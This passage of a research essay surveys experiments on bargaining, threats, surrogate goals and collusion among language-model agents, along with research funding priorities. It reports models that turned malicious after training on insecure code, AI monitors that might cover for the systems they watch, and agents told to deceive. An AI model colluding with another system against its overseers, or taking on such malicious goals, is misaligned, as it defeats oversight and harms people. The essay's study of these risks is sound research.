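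These results are the best evidence that capable agents will cooperate if they can make binding deals. But the experimenters enforced the contracts, which nobody could do for two hostile states. The games also have an obvious cooperative outcome, so the agents did not face the disagreement about fairness that made Stastny and colleagues' programs fail.

Promises can make outcomes worse in some games. Cobben and colleagues added contracts and messages to their stories based on the game of Chicken. Mutual crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. This resembles the danger of incompatible commitments, although the agents received the contracts in a prompt rather than negotiating them.

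The closest experiment with deliberate threats is *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026). In one example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his AI agent a surrogate goal, which is to care about Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as it cares about the attack ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

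For this to work, the agent must give in to the harmless threat exactly as often as it would to the harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this in 101 scenarios. Instructing the model to do this worked poorly. Training it further was much more accurate, and so was a procedure that detected the harmless threat, rewrote it as the harmful one, and, without telling the model about the change, asked it to respond. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

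The experiment shows that researchers can build a remedy for threats into a language model, at least roughly, but not how often AI agents would make threats or carry them out. All the additional training used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The method also requires the threatener to believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal, which a more capable agent might find easier to prove or to fake.

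### Reading the other side's strategy

Advanced AI systems might solve some problems of trust by inspecting each other, as in Tennenholtz's programs that cooperate with identical copies. Language models can now attempt a more flexible version. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they replaced every name with meaningless text.

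Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on Moonshot's Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponents' code. Agents told to use deception gained little from it. In a simulation where successful types became more common, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximized their own score displaced both.

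More information tends to help when there is one obvious way to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) found that greater transparency supported more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

However, full transparency did not settle every disagreement. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player writes its strategy in ordinary language, and Claude Opus 4.6 interprets it. One player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. The strategies that did best shared with cooperative players and kept everything when paired with exploiters.

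Two of Glass's cooperative strategies still did not share with each other, even though each could read the other's strategy. One punished players that were generous to everyone, because such generosity rewards exploiters. The other protected generous players and punished anyone who took from them. The same kind of disagreement about norms caused Stastny and colleagues' programs to fail, but here there was no hidden information.

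Even identical strategies can be ambiguous. Two players who each follow the rule "share if the other would share with me" could both share or both refuse, and reading the rule more carefully does not determine which will happen. More capable agents might agree on a way to choose between these outcomes, but they would have to do so before either made a conflicting commitment.

### Do more capable models cooperate more?

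Two studies suggested that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way. In games where players contribute to a shared fund, groups with a higher proportion of o1 agents earned less. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it gave less while still benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could join an institution that punished those who did not contribute, and the reasoning models joined less often and contributed less.

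Newer results don't support a simple division between models that reason and models that don't. In Tewolde and colleagues' games without any arrangement, all the recent models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time in most of the games.

How a researcher describes the game can matter more than the model's capability. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories based on Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of choices that were best for both players combined fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the Prisoner's Dilemma stories and left only the numbers, models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time. A model that cooperates in a story about weapons may therefore be responding to the story's moral tone, and might behave differently in a negotiation it treats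 as a calculation.

Cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is also a poor measure of how well an agent will bargain. An agent that defects when it has no reason to trust its partner may still sign and keep a good contract. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.24 with a mediator, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.76 and 0.87. The newer models were more selfish when nothing restrained them, but better at using an arrangement that made cooperation worthwhile. This supports the super-cooperative hypothesis for cases where agents can make enforceable deals and the right deal is obvious.

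### Why early lessons might last

Advanced AI systems may develop from today's models and inherit their tendencies. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent trained against too few kinds of opponent could become badly overconfident in an important dispute. A developer who reused that training for a more powerful successor might pass on the same weakness.

Early standards could also persist because an agent that switches alone does worse. Suppose many agents meet at random to play the unequal concert game, and each is equally likely to be either player. Agents that always choose Bach average 2.5 when they meet each other, and agents that always choose Stravinsky get 2. If 60% of agents already choose Stravinsky, a newcomer expects 1.2 from joining them (60% of 2) and 1.0 from choosing Bach (40% of 2.5). It will join the majority, even though agents would do better on average if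 they all switched to Bach. Research that helped developers choose a good standard early could therefore matter long after the first agents were obsolete.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has suggested that AI developers coordinate on the standards their agents use in bargaining. This suggestion seems more likely to remain useful than advice on correcting a particular model, but only if advanced systems cannot easily renegotiate the standard. Two systems that could both verify a switch to a different standard would have little reason to keep the old one.

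The strongest reason to expect lessons not to transfer is that advanced systems may have options that present ones lack. They might prove what they intend to do, make irreversible commitments, or merge into a jointly designed successor. An experiment on agents that can only exchange messages would not test these abilities, which could either cause conflict or prevent it.

Better reasoning will probably remove many of today's errors, such as following the opening offer or choosing an option because it is listed first. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options in games where players only had to match each other's choice, success fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The deeper bargaining problems do not depend on such errors. A party that cannot prove its strength may end up in a fight even when everyone reasons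 perfectly, and two agents can understand each other's idea of fairness and still refuse to adopt it. Lessons about incentives and about choosing between fair deals are therefore the most likely to last, while measured failure rates will probably become outdated quickly.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test this by having several developers prepare negotiating agents at three levels of capability, without telling each other which idea of fairness they had chosen. The agents would then play games in which several deals look fair, with agents from the same developer and from others. Some agents could bind themselves to a demand or a threat, some could inspect the other side's instructions, and some could do both or neither.

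Each agent should choose its commitment before seeing the other's. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) did something similar with messages, withholding the first agent's message until the second had written its own. Assigning commitments in some of the games, as *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) did with public promises, would also give every model the same opportunity to respond to commitments.

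The main result would be the share of the possible gain that the agents lost. Suppose the least capable agents from different developers lost 40%. If the most capable agents lost only 2%, even when they could make binding commitments, that would be good evidence that capability solves the problem. If they lost 2% when they couldn't make binding commitments but still lost 40% when they could, better reasoning would have fixed today's mistakes but not the bargaining problem. Researchers should also develop a remedy on the weakest agents and apply it unchanged to the strongest, because a lesson about the cause of a failure is of limited use if the remedy stops working.

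In a separate test of whether early habits last, a developer could train two versions of a model with opposite ideas of fairness and use each to help train a more capable successor. If the successors still disagreed about fairness after ordinary training, work on today's negotiators could affect much more powerful ones. If not, researchers would have more reason to wait and study the advanced systems directly.

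## Which research directions survive without suffering-focused premises

Whether a research project deserves money depends partly on which harm it would prevent. A trading halt that protects savers is worth having whatever one thinks about the distant future, but making a hostile AI system less cruel matters mainly to people who think some outcomes are far worse than extinction. The table shows how strongly each concern supports nine research directions. The ratings are judgements about the reasons for wanting the work, not about whether it would succeed.

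| Research direction | Present harms | Extinction | Vast suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agents in groups | Strong | Some | Some |
| Detecting and preventing collusion | Strong | Some | Weak |
| Stabilising fast automated systems | Strong | Some | Weak |
| Verification and credible commitment between rivals | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Bargaining methods and shared standards for AI negotiators | Some | Some | Strong |
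| Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements | Weak | Some | Strong |
| Preventing spite and similar preferences | Some | Some | Strong |
| Limiting harm from AI that is already misaligned | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Cooperation between agents that reason alike | Weak | Weak | Some |

People who reject suffering-focused ethics have good reason to support the first four directions and some reason to support the next three. The last two are hard to justify to them.

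### Testing groups and slowing them down

Researchers test agents in a group by putting agents with different owners into a simulated market, office or crisis and seeing what goes wrong. This work has broad support. Research on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly in the *Expert Survey* (2025), which scored topics by multiplying importance by tractability.

People with different worries can use the same simulator to run different scenarios. A hospital would test whether agents pass on urgent messages. Someone worried about extinction would test how rival military advisers react to a malfunction, and someone worried about vast suffering would look for agents that make threats and carry them out. Once a simulator exists, adding a scenario with threats costs little, so the simulator is the easiest expense for the three groups to share.

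Stabilising a fast system means interrupting a chain of reactions or weakening each reaction. In the earlier flash-war example, 15 exchanges in five minutes, each 20% stronger than the last, made the clash about 15 times as violent. If both sides had waited a minute before each response, there would have been only five exchanges, and the clash would have become about 2.5 times as violent. A financial exchange can impose such a delay on traders. Rival armies would have to agree to it and check that the other side's software complies with it, so the military version also needs research on verification. Suffering-focused ethics adds little to the case for this research, since a runaway reaction usually involves nobody who wants to cause suffering.

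### Making collusion unprofitable

Research on collusion has to find ways to detect it and penalties that discourage it. Garra's penalty for pricing agents follows economist Joseph Harrington's model, in which the form of the penalty matters as much as its size. Two sellers pay the same fixed fine whether they overcharge by 5 cents or 45, so if they collude at all, they may as well charge the higher price. Damages that grow with the overcharge reduce what they gain from each extra cent. In Harrington's model, fixed fines alone did not change the price a cartel eventually settled on, while higher damages or a better chance of detection lowered it.

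People who fear extinction have a different reason to study collusion, because they may need AI systems to watch other AI systems. Suppose a company uses two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If the monitors cover for the system they are watching, or miss the same actions, the second may add nothing. A competition authority and an alignment researcher could both test for collusion by staging a violation and seeing whether the other agents punish it, report it or hide it, but neither could simply reuse the other's results.

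### Promises that rivals can check

Verification tools let one party confirm who an agent acts for, what it has promised and whether anyone has modified it. Businesses already need some of this. For example, a buyer's agent should be able to confirm that a seller's agent has permission to sell and that the seller has not cheated anyone under another name.

Businesses can rely on courts and platforms to enforce a deal, but hostile states cannot. A funder concerned about present harms would therefore pay for identity checks, reputation systems and enforceable contracts, while one concerned about war would pay for ways to inspect a rival's system without learning how to defeat it. Inspection is a much harder problem, and commercial work may not solve it. The same inspection tools could also make an automated nuclear threat more believable.

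Developers could agree in advance on bargaining standards for agents that can trust each other but disagree about what is fair. The standards do not have to be ideal, because two agents that follow the same mediocre rule will do better than two that insist on different good ones.

Developers probably won't arrive at such a standard by accident. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and found that they behaved similarly in competition and coordination games but differed in how they cooperated. Companies that lose sales because their AI negotiators keep failing to agree will have a reason to fix the problem themselves, which weakens the case for charitable funding. The case is stronger for disputes in which a failed negotiation hurts people who are not customers of either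 company, and strongest if governments let AI systems negotiate for them.

### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

Bargaining will sometimes fail, and a surrogate goal is meant to make the failure harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in 2017.

Suppose an extortionist demands $5,000 from a company and threatens to destroy its records, which would cost the company $10,000 and the extortionist $2,000 in effort. The company's AI agent gives in 60% of the time. Whenever it refuses, the extortionist carries out the threat. The company then gives its agent a surrogate goal, which tells it to treat the extortionist burning $2,000 of their own money as equally bad as losing the records. The extortionist can then threaten to burn the money instead.

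| Threat | Company's expected loss | Extortionist's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the records | 60% × $5,000 + 40% × $10,000 = $7,000 | 60% × $5,000 − 40% × $2,000 = $2,200 |
| Burn $2,000 | 60% × $5,000 + 40% × $0 = $3,000 | 60% × $5,000 − 40% × $2,000 = $2,200 |

The surrogate goal saves the company from losing its records in the 40% of cases where it doesn't pay. In the other 60%, it pays someone who threatens to burn their own money, which looks foolish, but it would have paid in those cases anyway.

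With these numbers, the extortionist has no reason to prefer either threat. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. If the agent gave in 60% of the time even when the extortionist threatened to burn only $1,900, the harmless threat would be worth $2,240 to the extortionist, who would then choose it.

The agent has to respond to the harmless threat with some precision. If it gave in only 50% of the time because it knew nothing bad would happen, the harmless threat would be worth $1,500 and the extortionist would go back to threatening the records. If it gave in 70% of the time, the harmless threat would be worth $2,900 and extortion would pay better than before.

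A surrogate goal can distort an agent's other decisions. When Oesterheld and colleagues gave language models a surrogate goal about burning money, they also tested the models in 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons other than a threat. They did not want an agent to campaign against an art installation that burned banknotes, for example. A simple instruction changed the models' choices by a little over 5 percentage points when they reasoned before answering, and training combined with the instruction changed those choices by about 9 points. The procedure that rewrites harmless threats as harmful ones changed them by roughly 1 to 5 points, depending on the model.

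The company could instead commit never to pay, but this would not save its records from an extortionist who was also committed. A surrogate goal helps in that case, and the company doesn't need to predict who would have won the standoff.

Surrogate goals, which redirect threats toward a harmless loss, are very attractive to someone whose main fear is that an AI system will carry out a threat to cause vast suffering. They are much less attractive to someone who wants to stop extortion itself, such as the police, because the extortionist gains as much as before and has no reason to stop. Someone who fears extinction might value surrogate goals if they could redirect threats away from cities, but would first have to persuade a government to care about a harmless loss as much as about its own people.

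### Improving a game without agreeing who would win

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents play a game that is guaranteed to leave every party at least as well off as before. In another kind, two sides make the same demands as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

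*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this can work in a version of Chicken. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve", and both have promised to follow a rule that turns the two words into a real outcome. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| What the players choose | Ordinary game | New game |
|---|---|---|
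| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice is best against any given opponent, so the players should behave as they would have before. Neither does worse in any outcome, and both do better in most. They can accept the new game even if each is convinced that the other would have swerved.

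The extra value comes from an option the second player would never normally choose, which is to concede outright and get 0 while the first player gets 8. The second player always gets more by swerving, but conceding gives the highest total, so the players can promise to use it and share the proceeds. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of the 8, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash only 5 times in 12, and otherwise both swerve.

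An outsider can help in games without such an option. Suppose a crash is worth −18 to the two players combined, and every other outcome is worth 6. The players promise to choose a safe outcome whatever moves they write down, but to pay an outside bettor 24 if both write "dare". Each would then end up with −9, the same as in a crash, so their incentives don't change. They sell the bettor the right to this payment and keep the money. If each writes "dare" one time in six, both do so one time in 36, and the right is worth about 0.67. Two states could hardly insure themselves against nuclear war this way, because no bettor could make either of them pay a sum as painful as losing its cities.

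Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size, with three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements of this kind much more common and much more valuable. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the possible improvements, since the players could argue about how to divide the gains.

### Why agents might refuse a safe improvement

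Improvements that leave both sides better off can still fail if the sides cannot agree on which one to use. Agents may also demand more when conflict is less destructive. An agent that would demand half of a resource under the threat of a real war might demand 60% if it expects only a simulated one. Its rival will anticipate this and may refuse to take part. Agents could agree to make the same demands they would have made without the improvement, but DiGiovanni shows that this condition is ambiguous. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its rival takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the rival would refuse. Researchers have not settled which comparison matters.

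DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) made some progress on these problems in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. They found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demands. The result assumes that the agents commit at the same time, that each can check how the other would have responded to different offers, and that neither expects the offer to make a rival who refuses to take part bargain harder. DiGiovanni's current agenda covers what happens when these assumptions fail.

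Developers could also rule out safe improvements by accident. A company might sensibly forbid its AI system to change its own goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal, even to prevent something worse. Timing may also matter, since a surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments.

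DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without help, but that the chance of a mistake is large enough to justify research. This weakens the case for a large programme and strengthens the case for a modest one. Someone who doesn't put suffering first could reasonably ask AI companies to avoid rules that would prevent their systems from using safe improvements later, as long as this had few drawbacks, without treating the theory as an urgent priority.

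### Preventing spite

Spite can be general, aimed at a particular group, or vengeful, meaning that an agent wants to harm wrongdoers even if this deters nobody. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes several ways training could produce spite.

Research on how competition shapes AI agents survives without suffering-focused premises. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. A developer who rewards agents for their own points would discourage this, because the agent ends up with 9 points instead of 10, but one who keeps whichever agent scores higher would encourage it, because the agent ends up ahead, 9 to 7.

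Spite can also benefit an agent by frightening others. Rivals may concede more to an agent that plainly doesn't mind a damaging fight, so training that rewards good deals may favour agents that like fighting. An agent could also copy vengeful behaviour from people, or learn a reasonable punishment and apply it too broadly. The danger of applying it too broadly is greatest when punishment works well during training. If every agent cooperates for fear of retaliation, nobody ever retaliates, so nothing corrects an agent whose retaliation would be far too harsh.

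Developers have good reasons to train models through competition. *SPIRAL* (2025) had language models play against copies of themselves in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and the models' improved reasoning carried over to other tasks. A willingness to harm opponents might carry over too. The Center on Long-Term Risk has tested whether training on such games makes models spiteful, but its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) described the work as unpublished.

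Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more widely, is better evidence that harmful traits can spread. Researchers trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans, with up to half of the answers misaligned in some cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which contributed to this research, also helped develop a remedy called inoculation prompting. In one experiment, every training example was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the researchers added an instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model still used capitals but went back to answering in English. The instruction already prompted the model to use Spanish, so training did less to make Spanish its default. Researchers can use the same method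 to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait.

Developers could also score agents on their own results instead of their rank, use fewer zero-sum games, and remove vindictive examples from the training data. Agents would still need to be able to punish cheating. Rivals might also offer worse deals to an AI system they know to be less spiteful. The Center expects this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how the system was trained.

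Much of this research has wide appeal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives the example of Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot that briefly tended to threaten its users, which any company would want to avoid. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, also from the Center, argues that preventing malicious personalities probably reduces the risk of extinction-scale catastrophe as well as s-risks. That seems right, because an AI system that wants to harm people is dangerous even if it would do nothing worse than kill them. Suffering-focused ethics mainly affects how much to prioritize preventing spite over other faults, such as dishonesty or indifference.

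### When the AI system is already misaligned

Some research aims to limit the damage if alignment fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions* asks whether an AI system that doesn't achieve human goals could at least "fail safe", without causing astronomical suffering. The Center would prefer such a system to be indifferent to people rather than malicious.

To achieve this, developers would have to influence a system's goals even though they had failed to give it the goals they wanted. The Center considers two ways training might shape those goals. If traits learned early tend to last, developers could discourage spite at the start of training. Otherwise, they would need to change what the whole training process rewards. Both methods require developers to predict which goals will result, and the Center is not confident they can.

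People who only want to prevent extinction have little reason to fund this research unless it also makes a takeover less likely or improves survivors' chances of recovery. Those benefits come mostly from preventing malicious goals in general, which people can support without planning for a world where alignment has failed.

### Cooperation between agents that reason alike

In Hofstadter's letter game, each of twenty people could treat their own choice as evidence about what the others would choose. Copies of the same AI model might reason like this more reliably than people, because they think alike. They could then cooperate without communicating or threatening one another.

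One bad practical effect could be price collusion. In the standard pricing market, an ordinary seller that meets its rival only once should undercut. A seller that is sure its rival is a copy and will make the same choice keeps its price high, because it earns 33.7 if both charge the high price and 22.3 if both compete. This doesn't depend on future punishment, so the usual condition for stable collusion no longer applies. Competition authorities may therefore want to know whether models behave differently when they believe they are dealing with copies.

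The Center is interested in acausal trade, a much more speculative idea in which agents that cannot communicate act as if they had made a deal because each can predict how the other reasons. Its 2025 work included advice on preventing AI systems from making serious mistakes in such trades. Whether this matters depends on disputed theories of rational choice and on whether such distant agents exist. Someone could accept or reject the idea whether or not they accept suffering-focused ethics. Concern about present harms and ordinary fears of extinction give little reason to fund this work.

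### How values change the ranking

Two people can agree on every prediction and still choose different projects because they disagree about how bad the outcomes would be. Suppose Project X reduces the chance of a war by 0.1 percentage points, and the war would be one tenth as bad as extinction. Project Y reduces the chance of an outcome involving vast suffering by 0.001 percentage points, and that outcome would be W times as bad as extinction. Multiplying each reduction by the badness of the outcome gives X a value of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and Y a value of 0.001 × W. The projects tie when W is 10, and Y is worth more if W is higher.

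| How bad the outcome is compared with extinction | Value of X | Value of Y | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | X, by a factor of 5 |
| W = 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Neither |
| W = 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Y, by a factor of 10 |

Someone who thinks vast suffering would be twice as bad as extinction should choose X, while someone who thinks it would be 100 times as bad should choose Y. These numbers are invented, and the choice depends as much on predictions as on values. If Y reduces the chance of vast suffering by 0.01 points, the projects tie at W = 1. If it reduces that chance by only 0.0001 points, they tie at W = 100. People who seem to disagree about ethics may therefore disagree about whether the research would work.

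The two people might also prefer to fund something together. Suppose Project Z reduces the chance of the war 0.3 times as much as X does, and the chance of vast suffering 0.8 times as much as Y does. Its value is 0.003 + 0.0008 × W, which is 0.0046 at W = 2 and 0.083 at W = 100. Neither person would choose Z if they were funding a project alone. But Z gives the first person 46% of the value of their favourite project, compared with 20% from Y, and gives the second person 83%, compared with 10% from X. Research on preventing malicious personalities could plausibly be such a project.

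### When cooperation harms outsiders

Joint funding is harder when an outcome that one group wants is bad for another. A safe Pareto improvement protects only the players. If two companies are in a price war, an arrangement that guarantees higher profits for both may take the money from their customers. In the standard pricing market, moving from competition to the joint-profit price earns the sellers about 23 more per day in total and costs customers about 39, according to the same demand formula.

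Even removing spite can help sellers collude. Suppose that each seller in that market loses half a point of satisfaction for every point its rival earns. Undercutting becomes more tempting and a price war less unpleasant. With the same prices, the high price now lasts only if sellers give tomorrow's profit a weight of at least about 72%, up from about 40%. Spite therefore benefits customers by making the high price harder to sustain. This doesn't justify making AI systems spiteful, but it shows that a trait that makes war more likely can make collusion less likely.

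Whether a trait is desirable in an AI system depends on where the system is used and what risks one expects. A seller that sets its prices at random can help customers, but an unpredictable participant would be dangerous in a nuclear crisis. Someone who expects alignment to fail may want AI systems to distrust each other, while someone who expects the systems to serve rival governments may want them to cooperate well.

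Researchers can reduce the risk that cooperation between AI systems harms outsiders by including customers, civilians or a human supervisor in simulated negotiations, and counting a deal as a failure if it benefits the negotiators at the outsiders' expense. Funders can also favour tools for agreements that people can read and cancel over tools that make AI systems better at cooperating in general. These measures won't remove every conflict between protecting outsiders and reaching agreements, since governments sometimes need secrecy to reach a deal, and a promise that anyone can cancel may not reassure a rival.

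The Center takes some of these risks into account. DiGiovanni's agenda focuses on specific mistakes in reasoning about safe improvements, partly because changing a model's general approach to bargaining could have large unintended effects. The Center also plans to keep its test of AI systems' ability to do this research private for now, so that companies don't use it to train models.

### What the two main organisations prioritise

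The Center's priorities have narrowed since Clifton's 2020 agenda. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) wrote that most of its research effort would go into experimental work that outsiders could easily understand, to build a reputation in the wider AI safety community. By the end of 2025, the Center had settled on two main subjects, malicious personalities in language models and safe Pareto improvements, and was seeking $400,000 for its 2026 plans.

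The Center's work on personalities used to concentrate on measuring traits that could cause suffering through conflict. It now tries to understand and steer how harmful traits arise, including a desire to cause suffering when there is no dispute. Its work on safe improvements involves testing whether current models make commitments that would rule out such improvements, persuading AI companies to keep the option open, and preparing to give more of the research to AI assistants.

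The Cooperative AI Foundation has moved in a different direction. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, published in June 2026, offered grants of up to $1 million for research on large numbers of agents with different owners. The four priorities are realistic test environments, the science of how networks of agents behave and fail, systems for identity, reputation and commitment, and ways to monitor and control groups of agents in use. These closely match the top half of the table. The announcement does not mention surrogate goals, spite or outcomes worse than extinction.

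The two organisations still support some of the same research. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for the Center's experiments on spite. According to its list of grants (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024), it also gave $500,000 to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory run by Vincent Conitzer, who has worked with Oesterheld on surrogate goals. It hosted a talk on safe Pareto improvements in its *Fellows' Spotlight* series.

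The shared projects show that the foundation will fund some work on the Center's concerns, but its largest recent call reflects different priorities. A researcher who wanted to build a system for verifying promises between agents could probably interest both organisations, while one who wanted to make a misaligned AI system less cruel would find much more interest at the Center.
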